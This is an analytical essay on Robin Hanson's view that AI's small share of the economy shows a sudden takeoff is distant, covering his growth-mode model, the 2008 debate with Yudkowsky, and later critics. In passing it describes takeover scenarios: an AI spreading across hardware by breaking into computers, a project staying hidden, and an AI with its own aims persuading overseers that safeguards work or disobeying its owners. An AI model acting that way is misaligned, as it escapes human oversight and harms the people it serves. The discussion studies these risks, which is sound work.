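# Robin Hanson's argument that AI's small economic share shows fast takeoff is distant

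## Foom, growth modes and the 2008 debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) still makes up a small part of the world economy. The economist Robin Hanson, who has put its share at under 5%, thinks this is good evidence that a sudden takeoff (a rapid climb from present AI to machines far more capable than people) is a long way off. Hanson teaches at George Mason University and was earlier an AI researcher, with nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*.

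Foom is a local takeoff, in which one AI project starts small and improves itself so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson 2017) describes the steps. A small team has an AI system, and the resources of both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture that makes the system much better, and team and system together then quickly find several related innovations. (Hanson allows for a variant in which the system instead crosses some threshold of size, beyond which its abilities grow disproportionately.) Meanwhile, everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Eventually the system is better than the rest of the world put together at one key task, either stealing resources or making itself smarter, and it grows from there until it has in effect taken over. The whole process takes hours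 to months.

In a global takeoff, by contrast, the whole world economy shifts to much faster growth, with many competing AI suppliers, and no single project has to get far ahead. Hanson stresses that a believer in foom must think one small team will outrun everybody else combined, not just that machines will soon be far smarter than people and that a world full of them will grow much faster than ours. If no team can do this, he argues, law, competition, social norms and politics can keep AI projects in check much as they now do firms and governments.

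Hanson believes that advanced AI is far off and that one small project is unlikely ever to overtake the world. A reader could accept either claim without the other.

### Growth modes

Hanson thinks fast growth is possible, and he made the case for it in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000). The paper fits curves to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what the world produces, going back to two million B.C. The economic historian Brad De Long had worked out most of the early figures from population estimates, since income per head stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates based on genetics, which put the human population of two million years ago at about ten thousand. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to look at output, rather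 than population, over so long a period.

The idea is that history consists of a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. To join one mode to the next, Hanson uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper and a smaller a makes it more gradual. The switch might be sharper, for example, when the new way of life competes with the old for the same land and labor. The fit gives a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for that of industry, which is why the industrial revolution looks drawn out. The growth of animal brains appears at the top for comparison, though it isn't an economic mode.

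| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | about 145 times |

The past speed-ups were similar in size, and the forecast assumes the next one will be too. Dividing 6.3 years by each past speed-up gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

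To estimate when the next growth mode will begin, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last for about as much growth as earlier modes did. If growth is measured by the total increase in world product, the two previous economic modes imply dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, and brain growth implies 2072. If it is measured by how many times each mode's own contribution doubled, the dates are 2067, 2075 and 2120.

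Hanson also sketched a transition in which the new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. Growth that year is 6% above its previous rate (3% a year would become about 3.2%), and the year before, the difference is under 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in all the time from two million B.C. to 2040. Anyone who watched only total growth would therefore get a few years' notice at most. But the new mode might exist on a small scale long before that, and could be recognized by how fast it grows. Hanson's example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. On this model a small sector can be the start of a new growth mode, and its growth rate is a better clue to this than its size.

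The forecast's reliability is uncertain because it rests on only three speed-ups, one of which compares the size of animal brains with the output of human beings. The forecast also changed as Hanson revised it. In June 1998, when he announced the work on a mailing list as *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave the next doubling time as between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision, he gave the one to two weeks cited above and called a dramatic change within a century likely. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

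Some of this comes from the choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, though it needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson finds hard to interpret. With that formula, the estimated next doubling time ranges from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. His preferred model got the industrial doubling time nearly right (6.4 years) but placed the industrial mode's crossover around 2060, forty years later than when fitted to the full data. It also predicted 22-fold economic growth over the twentieth century, while the actual figure was 37-fold. He concluded that the timing is less reliable than the growth rates.

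Even the growth rates look doubtful now. The old and new growth modes should have counted equally at the crossover in 2020, putting world growth at about 5.5% a year and rising toward about 11%. Actual growth has been nearer 3%, with no sign of such a rise.

A rival reading has no separate modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. When the economy doubles, the amount it adds each year is multiplied by about 2.8 to 3.4, whereas under steady exponential growth it would only double. Hanson tried a smooth curve of this accelerating kind and got an average error of 10%, much worse than with his modes. But a good fit proves less than it seems to, because, as a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* points out, every model fits if whatever the curve misses is called "error", with no account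 of how the errors behave. The data are also too weak to support firm conclusions, and Hanson himself, in *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the figures for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

I think the forecast is a reason to keep treating very fast growth as possible, but it is almost no help in predicting when that growth would happen.

In 2008 Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. But he expects that if growth speeds up again, it will do so for the world economy as a whole.

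### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson argued about foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with him. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They agreed on a fair amount, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom object to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

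Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses each round of better tools to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argues that it fell short because good tools need "thousands of small insights" on top of the few big ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

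Hanson had been making a similar argument for a decade. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on a mailing list, he reasoned that if AI progress came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

The underlying issue is lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. The lumpier progress is, the further ahead one lucky team can get. Leaks of information, shared standards and trade narrow the gap, because rivals copy the leader and the leader's suppliers share in its gains. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason the winners in farming and industry dominated much less than the earliest life, which seems to have wiped out every competitor. He later made the same point with cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars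 because of how the city works, yet nobody fears that someone will discover a deep theory of cities and use it to take over the world. Cities work well because people get many details right, and Hanson thinks minds are like that too.

Yudkowsky argued that the comparison with Engelbart failed because Engelbart's tools got better but the brains using them stayed the same. Throughout human history, he said, science and technology have accumulated while the machinery doing the thinking has hardly changed, and an AI that redesigns itself would end that. He objected to the growth modes for the same reason, saying that Hanson was "drawing the wrong graph" by plotting results against time instead of against the thinking power that went in.

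Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explains the difference with a bond. Someone who collects a fixed return m on a fixed investment has y = mt after time t. If they reinvest the returns, dy/dt = my, so y grows exponentially as e^(mt). Human progress is already roughly exponential with unchanging brains, so Yudkowsky expected that once the results fed back into the brain, the process would either fizzle out or go foom. He thought a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't determine whether growth is fast or slow. That seems right, and Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff.

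The equation also doesn't show whether growth would be local. If better software helps everyone write better software, the whole world speeds up and no project gains on the rest. Foom requires the feedback to be much stronger inside one project than outside it, and Hanson kept challenging this point. Yudkowsky's better arguments are about advantages that one project could have to itself. Humans and chimpanzees have very different powers despite having very similar brains, and he said this lightly suggests that a few last changes can make a huge difference. And while our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. A project like that could look insignificant until very late, so Yudkowsky didn't expect any warning signs in the economy.

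Hanson answered that if changes to the thinking process matter most, history's great speed-ups in growth should line up with inventions like writing and science. Writing did appear around the same time as farming, but few people could write and it didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without setting off an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about the speed at which good designs appear, which population and output measure badly. That may be true, but it makes his theory much harder to check against the historical record than Hanson's.

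Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how quick a foom had to be. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret for two years.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired it because he thought that what a system knows matters more than its architecture, while Yudkowsky called it hopeless. Language models have since learned from text without anyone entering the facts by hand, so Yudkowsky seems to have been right about Cyc. But they need an enormous amount of text, which fits better with Hanson's view that a capable mind has to know a great deal.

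### The Age of Em

In 2008 Hanson guessed that the first human-level machines would be emulations, and *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the world they would create. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Once an em can do a job, its owner can make as many copies as there are computers to run them. Factories could then produce workers, who now take about twenty years to raise and train, and the economy would double in weeks or months. The book thus provides a mechanism for growth at about the speed Hanson had estimated from past growth modes.

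The em scenario is still a global takeoff, with a great many ems working and trading in a competitive economy. The book also describes the rival scenario, in much the same steps as the 2017 post, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson does grant that ems could arrive rather suddenly, since an em that almost works isn't much use to anyone.

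Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. It certainly weakens his forecast of which technology would come first. But the growth modes never depended on brain emulation, and Hanson still forecasts another transition, though over a longer period. In 1998 he thought it might come within about 50 years. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he places it "sometime in the next few centuries" and expects it to last roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster.

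## Hanson's argument from AI's small share of the economy

No single post of Hanson's contains the whole argument. He makes parts of it in blog posts and interviews from 2012 onward, and this is a reconstruction:

1. A technology that does much of the world's work earns a similar share of the world's income.
2. AI earns only a small share.
3. Innovation across a wide field mostly comes in many small steps, so AI's share should rise gradually and people will see it rising.
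4. So a large transition isn't near, and most work on controlling advanced AI can wait.

AI's small share of the economy is evidence only about timing. It can't count against foom, because a foom starts with a project that is tiny on a global scale, and AI's share could look much as it does now the day before one starts. The claim that AI advances in small steps does count against foom, but it doesn't give a date by itself, since small steps can follow one another quickly.

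### What a transformative technology would earn

In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), Hanson responded to a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that computers put about 47% of US employment at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. He treated deep learning, the new technology at the time, as a better way of making predictions from data. He reasoned that if it caused a change that big, it would create value equal to a substantial fraction of the world economy and earn a similar fraction of world income. The prediction industry would have to grow vastly in a short time, and firms that tried the new methods should already be succeeding at an astonishing rate, with new revenue in many lines of business.

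Hanson was hearing the opposite. An expert had told him that most firms that think they want advanced machine learning really need linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) on cleaned-up data, and almost all the people who worked on such projects agreed. Hanson compared innovations in machine learning to innovations in pipes. An innovation that makes every pipe cheaper could be worth as much as the world spends on pipes, or more. One that improves only the very largest pipes allows dramatic demonstrations but is worth less, because most of the value is in small pipes. He put deep learning with the largest pipes because it needed a lot of data and scarce specialists.

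Hanson allowed for exceptions, such as self-driving cars. But even if they displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range of job automation. He would call the pace unusual only if another ten occupations as large as driving were automated in the same period, and even that wouldn't amount to half of all jobs in two decades.

The pipe comparison fits AI much less well now than it did in 2016. A firm then usually needed a large dataset of its own to get much out of deep learning, whereas a developer now trains a language model once on an enormous amount of text and anyone can use it for small jobs. Hanson's more general point, that somebody should be paying for a technology that does much of the world's work, doesn't depend on the comparison, but it does depend on a link between value and income that is weaker than he suggests. When many suppliers compete,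 prices fall toward cost and customers keep most of the benefit. Hanson expects AI to come from many competing suppliers at similar prices, so its income could be far below the value of the work it does.

In a 2022 post on his blog, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson calls AI "only a rather minor contribution to our economy (<5%)". He names no source in the text, and doesn't explain what he counts as AI or whether he means revenue, spending or value added. The figure is easy to accept as an upper limit for 2022, but the exact share matters because 5% has to double just over three times to reach half the economy, while 0.1% has to double about nine times.

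Hanson states the argument most directly in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated magazine piece from the time of GPT-3. He writes that the world pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. Once AI's share of this spending gets high, he argues, it will be time to worry about AI displacing people, but that share "has long been very low and has been rising very slowly".

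Hanson's conclusion about timing depends on how fast AI's share of the economy grows. If the share doubled every twenty years, it would take about 66 years to go from 5% to 50%. If it doubled every two years, it would take less than seven years. Both paths are gradual, but only the slower one supports his conclusion.

### Whether progress comes in small steps

Hanson accepts that change is often lumpy within a narrow field. In the 2022 post he argues that the lumps average out over a wider field, and that "mental tasks" is a wider category than energy, transport or shelter. A few insights that suddenly put one team's AI far ahead of all the others would therefore be a bigger lump than any breakthrough that transformed all of energy.

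Hanson cites research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he gives the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Progress wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. As he had argued about Engelbart's tools, a big idea also needs many small ones, and this spreads out its effects.

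Hanson also uses citations as evidence. In a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he quotes a paper in *Science* that found most disciplines have the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson reasoned that if AI research were unusually lumpy, a few AI papers would collect an unusually large share of the citations. He said that seeing this could change his mind and predicted that recent machine learning would look ordinary, but he didn't run the test.

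Citations are a poor measure for this purpose. The same *Science* paper describes a model in which papers that already have many citations attract more, and this process could produce the same curve in every field, whatever the size of its discoveries. Hanson added a similar objection to his own post, that citations might reflect a discovery's rank within its field instead of its size, though he thought this unlikely. In the 2019 interview he granted that lumpiness may differ between fields "in some more fundamental sense". AI's progress might therefore be unusual even if its citations look ordinary.

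A commenter on the 2018 post raised a harder problem. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them alone added to the explosive yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Research can therefore advance in small steps while the resulting ability jumps, and foom depends on the jump in ability. Hanson counts nuclear weapons as a historical exception, which is fair as a statement about averages, but the dispute is over whether AI will be another exception.

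Yudkowsky thought he had already seen such a jump in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that discarded all human knowledge of the game and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed, and the same goes for one big gain in AI. He said two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He didn't specify how big the second would have to be, so it is hard to say whether language models qualify.

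*Foom Update* (May 2022) gives more direct evidence about foom. Hanson observed that the best of the new AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. He also noted that they had done "basically zero" self-improvement, a remark about the systems of 2022 that is now out of date. The narrow gap between the leaders counts against the idea that one team will outrun everyone else, but not by much, because believers in foom also expect the projects to be close together until one breaks away. Hanson himself called the evidence weak.

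In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson agrees that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he argues that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that even then large parts of the world grew together. In a recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he roughly estimated that perhaps 10% of the proto-humans took off as *Homo sapiens*. He said that farming spread about half by farmers moving in and half by locals adopting it, and that industry began in northern Europe and then spread to the rest of the world. He finds it crazy to expect that only six people out of eight billion would come out ahead in the next revolution.

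This history is good evidence against foom, the scenario in which one small project takes over. It gives weaker support to Hanson's claim that everyone will see the change coming, because an innovation that half the world shares can still arrive suddenly.

AI could also become concentrated without any sudden discovery if one system did many tasks. Hanson discussed this in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah expected a single unified system to do better at most tasks. Hanson compared their worry to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. He argued that firms stay smaller than that because doing work in-house is mainly worthwhile when the work needs close coordination or is hard to write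 a contract for. So far Shah looks right about scope, since one language model can translate, write programs and hold a conversation. But several companies sell such models, and Hanson cares most about how concentrated the supply is.

### From small steps to a late date

Lumpiness also affects how likely an early surprise is. In the 2019 interview, Hanson supposed that the expected wait for human-level AI is two centuries. If human-level AI depends on one discovery that could come in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, and he agreed that such a chance for next year would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it depends on many small advances, those that come early offset those that come late, and the wait will be two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%.

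A simple model gives the same figures. Suppose AI needs n advances, one after another, each with the same average wait and each equally likely to come at any moment. The standard deviation of the total wait, as a fraction of its average, is then

1/√n.

If AI requires one advance and the average time to arrival is 200 years, the standard deviation is also 200 years, and there is a 22% chance that AI arrives within 50 years. If it requires a hundred advances and the average is the same, the standard deviation is 20 years, which matches Hanson's figure of 10% of the average, and the chance of arrival within 50 years is almost zero.

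But the 200-year figure needs separate support. Progress in small steps reduces the role of luck, but we could still be ignorant of how many steps are left. Hanson concedes that a person with no idea how close we are should treat the arrival date as more or less random. He thinks we do have some idea, because researchers with long and broad experience of AI can tell that we are "not almost there". AI's small share of the economy is a cruder measure of how far we have left to go.

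### Hanson's dates

His main attempt to measure the distance directly is an informal survey, *AI Progress Estimate*, which he began in 2012 and added to until 2017. He asked experienced researchers how far their part of AI had come in twenty years, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. If the fraction is f and the pace stays the same, the remaining time is 20(1 − f)/f years. The last column below applies that formula to some of the answers.

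| Researcher | Field | Asked in | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Probability methods | 2012 | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
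| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in last five years | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that if the pace doesn't change, human-level AI is probably a century or more away, and possibly many centuries. The later answers he collected already cast doubt on the assumption of a steady pace. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but from 2014 on, four people reported acceleration in the last few years, including all three he asked between July 2015 and July 2016, while two reported a slowdown. Language processing also advanced far faster than the formula predicts. Cardie's answer implies human-level ability around 2093 and Kautz's around 2196, yet within ten years of both answers the public was using chatbots that could converse fluently on almost any subject.

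Hanson's survey had about fifteen respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. The same source notes that a few subfields might reach human level long before the others, and that these might be enough for people to call the result general AI. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that researchers asked directly for a date put human-level AI only thirty or forty years away. One of her possible explanations is that Hanson's small sample happened to catch slow subfields or people who are hard to impress.

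Hanson thinks the direct answers are the less reliable ones. In the 2019 interview, he pointed out that when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the dates were about twice as far away as when it asked when computers could do nearly everything. He thinks this is because people generally neglect messy details when they think about distant and abstract things. But the inconsistency is a reason to doubt all such answers, including the ones he collected.

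Hanson's own forecasts have stayed distant. In 2017 he spoke of several centuries, and in the 2019 interview of at least one century and perhaps more. In *AI Risk, Again*, which he wrote after the release of ChatGPT, he forecast another economic transition in the next few centuries. His most precise forecast, in the magazine piece, is a median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His reason is that AI's fraction of pay is low and rising slowly, but he gives no calculation that leads from that fraction to 2150.

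Since then he has found a new reason to expect a delay. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, which by its own arithmetic dates from about 2023, he assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. Birth rates are falling, so he expects population to peak in about thirty years, the economy to shrink afterward and innovation to nearly stop, perhaps for centuries. To estimate how much innovation is left, he asks how long an economy that doubles every D years would take to produce as much as one that halves every H years will produce in its whole future. The first produces an amount proportional to D(2^(T/D) − 1) in T years, and the second an amount proportional to H, so

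T = D log₂(1 + H/D).

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60 years (1.48 children per woman), T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Other birth rates give 58 to 92 years' worth. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI in that time. If his median of 2150 assumes innovation at today's pace, human-level AI would need decades more innovation than this and would not arrive until the population recovered.

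In the Info-Tech interview, from about 2026, Hanson goes further in the same direction. He says he has come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future he described in *The Age of Em* will be delayed longer than he had hoped. His reason is cultural and has little to do with how well AI works. He says the world used to have hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and the ones with bad habits died out. It now has a few very large cultures, too few for that kind of selection to work, so he expects our civilization to decline and others to replace it. He gives no new date for AI in that discussion. The dozen posts he published between mid-September and late October 2026 are nearly all about culture and morality, and none has a title about when AI will arrive.

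### The case for waiting

Asya Bergal, who interviewed Hanson in 2019 alongside Robert Long, thinks these long timelines explain much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk. Bergal (2019) was struck that Hanson put human-level AI much further off than the fifty years AI researchers tend to give.

Hanson's first reason to wait is that we will know more later. In the interview he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no useful information, and he thinks efforts to control a technology have usually depended on its details. His second reason is that money invested now will pay for much more research later. He also worries that decades of warnings about a danger that hasn't arrived will make the public take them less seriously when they are needed.

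He expects most failures to be familiar ones. In the 2022 post he describes an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army and stopped obeying its owners could do more damage, but human managers and generals sometimes disobey too, and competition from other firms and armies limits the harm. He suggests liability insurance for harm to bystanders. If the next transition takes about a decade, as he forecasts in *AI Risk, Again*, there should be plenty of time for ordinary testing to detect an AI whose aims differ from its owners'.

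Waiting also avoids the harm of slowing AI down. Hanson believes that fear-driven regulation has kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years, and that such regulation could stop AI progress altogether even if its supporters only meant to delay it.

Hanson makes an exception for foom, the scenario in which one system could take over suddenly and without warning. People would have to act beforehand, and he calls early work "perfectly plausible" on that assumption. He does not object to small groups studying the possibility on small budgets, but he is puzzled that many experts reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still treat AI risk as urgent.

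One answer is that they expect advanced AI soon. Hanson says in the interview that people should build up a field when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until they need it. By that rule, someone who expects human-level AI in ten or fifteen years should start now, even if progress is perfectly smooth and no project ever gets far ahead. Such a person also has working AI systems to study, which someone in the year 1000 did not.

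## Why critics think a takeoff could begin while AI's share is small

Someone who expects human-level AI within ten or fifteen years has to explain why AI earns so little today. Hanson's critics have offered three explanations: a foom would leave AI's share of the economy small until the very end, AI could become dangerous before it had much effect on output, and it could transform AI research before it transformed other work.

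### How much a small share should count

Yudkowsky has held since the 2008 debate that a project on the verge of foom could look insignificant. Liron Shapira, who shares that view, wrote *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in 2023 in reply to Hanson's latest summary of his position. Hanson had pointed out that worry about automation has surged roughly every three decades since the 1930s, each time after impressive demonstrations, and that the people who feared a rapid explosion were wrong every time. Shapira doesn't treat those episodes as evidence, because he believes there is a critical threshold somewhere near human-level ability and that the effects of AI below it reveal little about AI above it. He compares the present to a pile of uranium just before the point where each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

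A real uranium pile gives some warning, though. If each split causes k others on average, and k is below 1, the pile multiplies a steady trickle of neutrons from outside by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Counting neutrons would therefore show that the pile was nearing the threshold at k = 1, even though it might not feel warm. If AI is similar, the useful measure is how much AI contributes to its own improvement, and AI's income is a poor guide to that.

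An example with invented numbers shows how much a small share should change someone's mind. Suppose p is the chance they give to a takeoff within ten years, s is the chance of seeing a small share today if a takeoff is coming, and n is the chance of seeing one if it isn't. After they see a small share, the chance of a takeoff should be

ps / (ps + (1 − p)n).

Suppose p is 20% and n is 97%. If the takeoff would be a foom, we should expect AI's share to be small today, so let s be 90%. If it would be gradual, AI should already be earning a lot, so let s be 20%.

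| Kind of takeoff | Chance before | Small share if takeoff is coming | Small share if not | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | 20% | 90% | 97% | 19% |
| Gradual | 20% | 20% | 97% | 5% |

AI's small economic share barely changes the probability of foom, a sudden takeoff, but cuts the probability of a gradual takeoff by three quarters. Someone who began with 10% on each would end with about 10% on foom and 2% on a gradual takeoff. They would think a takeoff less likely overall, but would now expect it to be sudden if one came.

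The dispute is therefore about lumpiness, because AI's small share is strong evidence for people who agree with Hanson that AI advances in small steps and very weak evidence for people who don't. Even for the first group, it would be weaker if AI's share were doubling every year, since a small share today would then be quite likely even with a gradual takeoff on the way. Raising s from 20% to 60% in the gradual case raises the final chance from 5% to 13%.

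Hanson replies that nobody should start with a high chance of foom. In 2008 he put it below 1%, based on how innovation usually goes, and AI's small share barely changes an estimate that low. Shapira objects to this use of history. He says people would use physics, not past rates of economic change, to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. A commenter defending Hanson's side replied that Shapira calls historical rates arbitrary, "but you offer no other basis for estimating such rates". That seems fair, because Shapira gives reasons to think foom is possible, but his bomb example doesn't help anyone estimate how likely it is.

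Another commenter on the post questioned the best precedent for a threshold, the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The commenter cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as evidence that humans' advantage comes mainly from passing on knowledge better, rather than from a new core of general intelligence. If Henrich is right, the human case looks more like Hanson's slow build-up of details shared across a community.

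Commenters also debated whether a project's owners would notice a foom under way. The defender of Hanson's side complained that critics use the AI's superintelligence to explain why nobody stops it, although it only becomes superintelligent after the foom. A software developer replied that an AI would not need superintelligence to go unstopped. As of 2023, developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous, and their training runs had no automatic cutoff. Even ordinary testing misses a lot. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software used across the internet, went undetected for about seven years.

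### Danger before output

A second objection applies even if AI advances in small steps. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He had heard a version of Hanson's argument, that transformative AI must be more than five years off because AI would otherwise have massive economic uses already. Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He answers that AI's abilities cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different abilities and each follows after its own delay, so there is little reason to expect them to arrive together. He compares forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

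The danger might come while AI's economic share is still small, partly because new abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that automates ordinary jobs has to be cheaper than the workers, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant strategist. Speeding up the whole economy also takes time, because firms have to design products, build factories and chip plants, and displace established competitors. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo also thinks an AI with aims of its own might only have to persuade the people in charge that the existing safeguards work, when plenty of respected experts would already be saying so.

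His historical example is European empire. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear that European culture would shape the world. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850, so anyone relying on growth figures would have recognized Europe's influence at least 150 years late.

Hanson could reply that this example supports him, because many rival powers built those empires over two centuries and no small group overtook everyone else. But as Kokotajlo points out, the Europeans built them while fighting one another. Their competition did not protect the people they conquered, and Hanson relies on competition to keep AI in check.

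A better reply is that Hanson watches AI's share of spending, which would rise well before total growth did. This accounts for the delay between early sales and faster growth, but not for a government that keeps its best AI off the market or a single costly system with great influence and few customers. Kokotajlo's own claim is modest. He says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up, and he wants people to stop assuming that the order is fixed.

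### AI research before other work

The third objection is that AI could transform AI research while still playing a minor part in other work. AI companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, their staff work almost entirely on computers, and they get the newest models first. The companies also don't sell the work their models do internally, so even an enormous speed-up in that work might not show up in AI revenue until better products come out.

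Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires experienced specialists in software, machine learning and security to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

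chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and the update found some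 abilities still improving exponentially. The growth rate is more certain than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

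An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job that fills a working day. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, and the people it timed had about as much background as a new hire. Models do worse when success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. This seriously limits self-improvement, because researchers have to decide what is worth trying as well as write the code.

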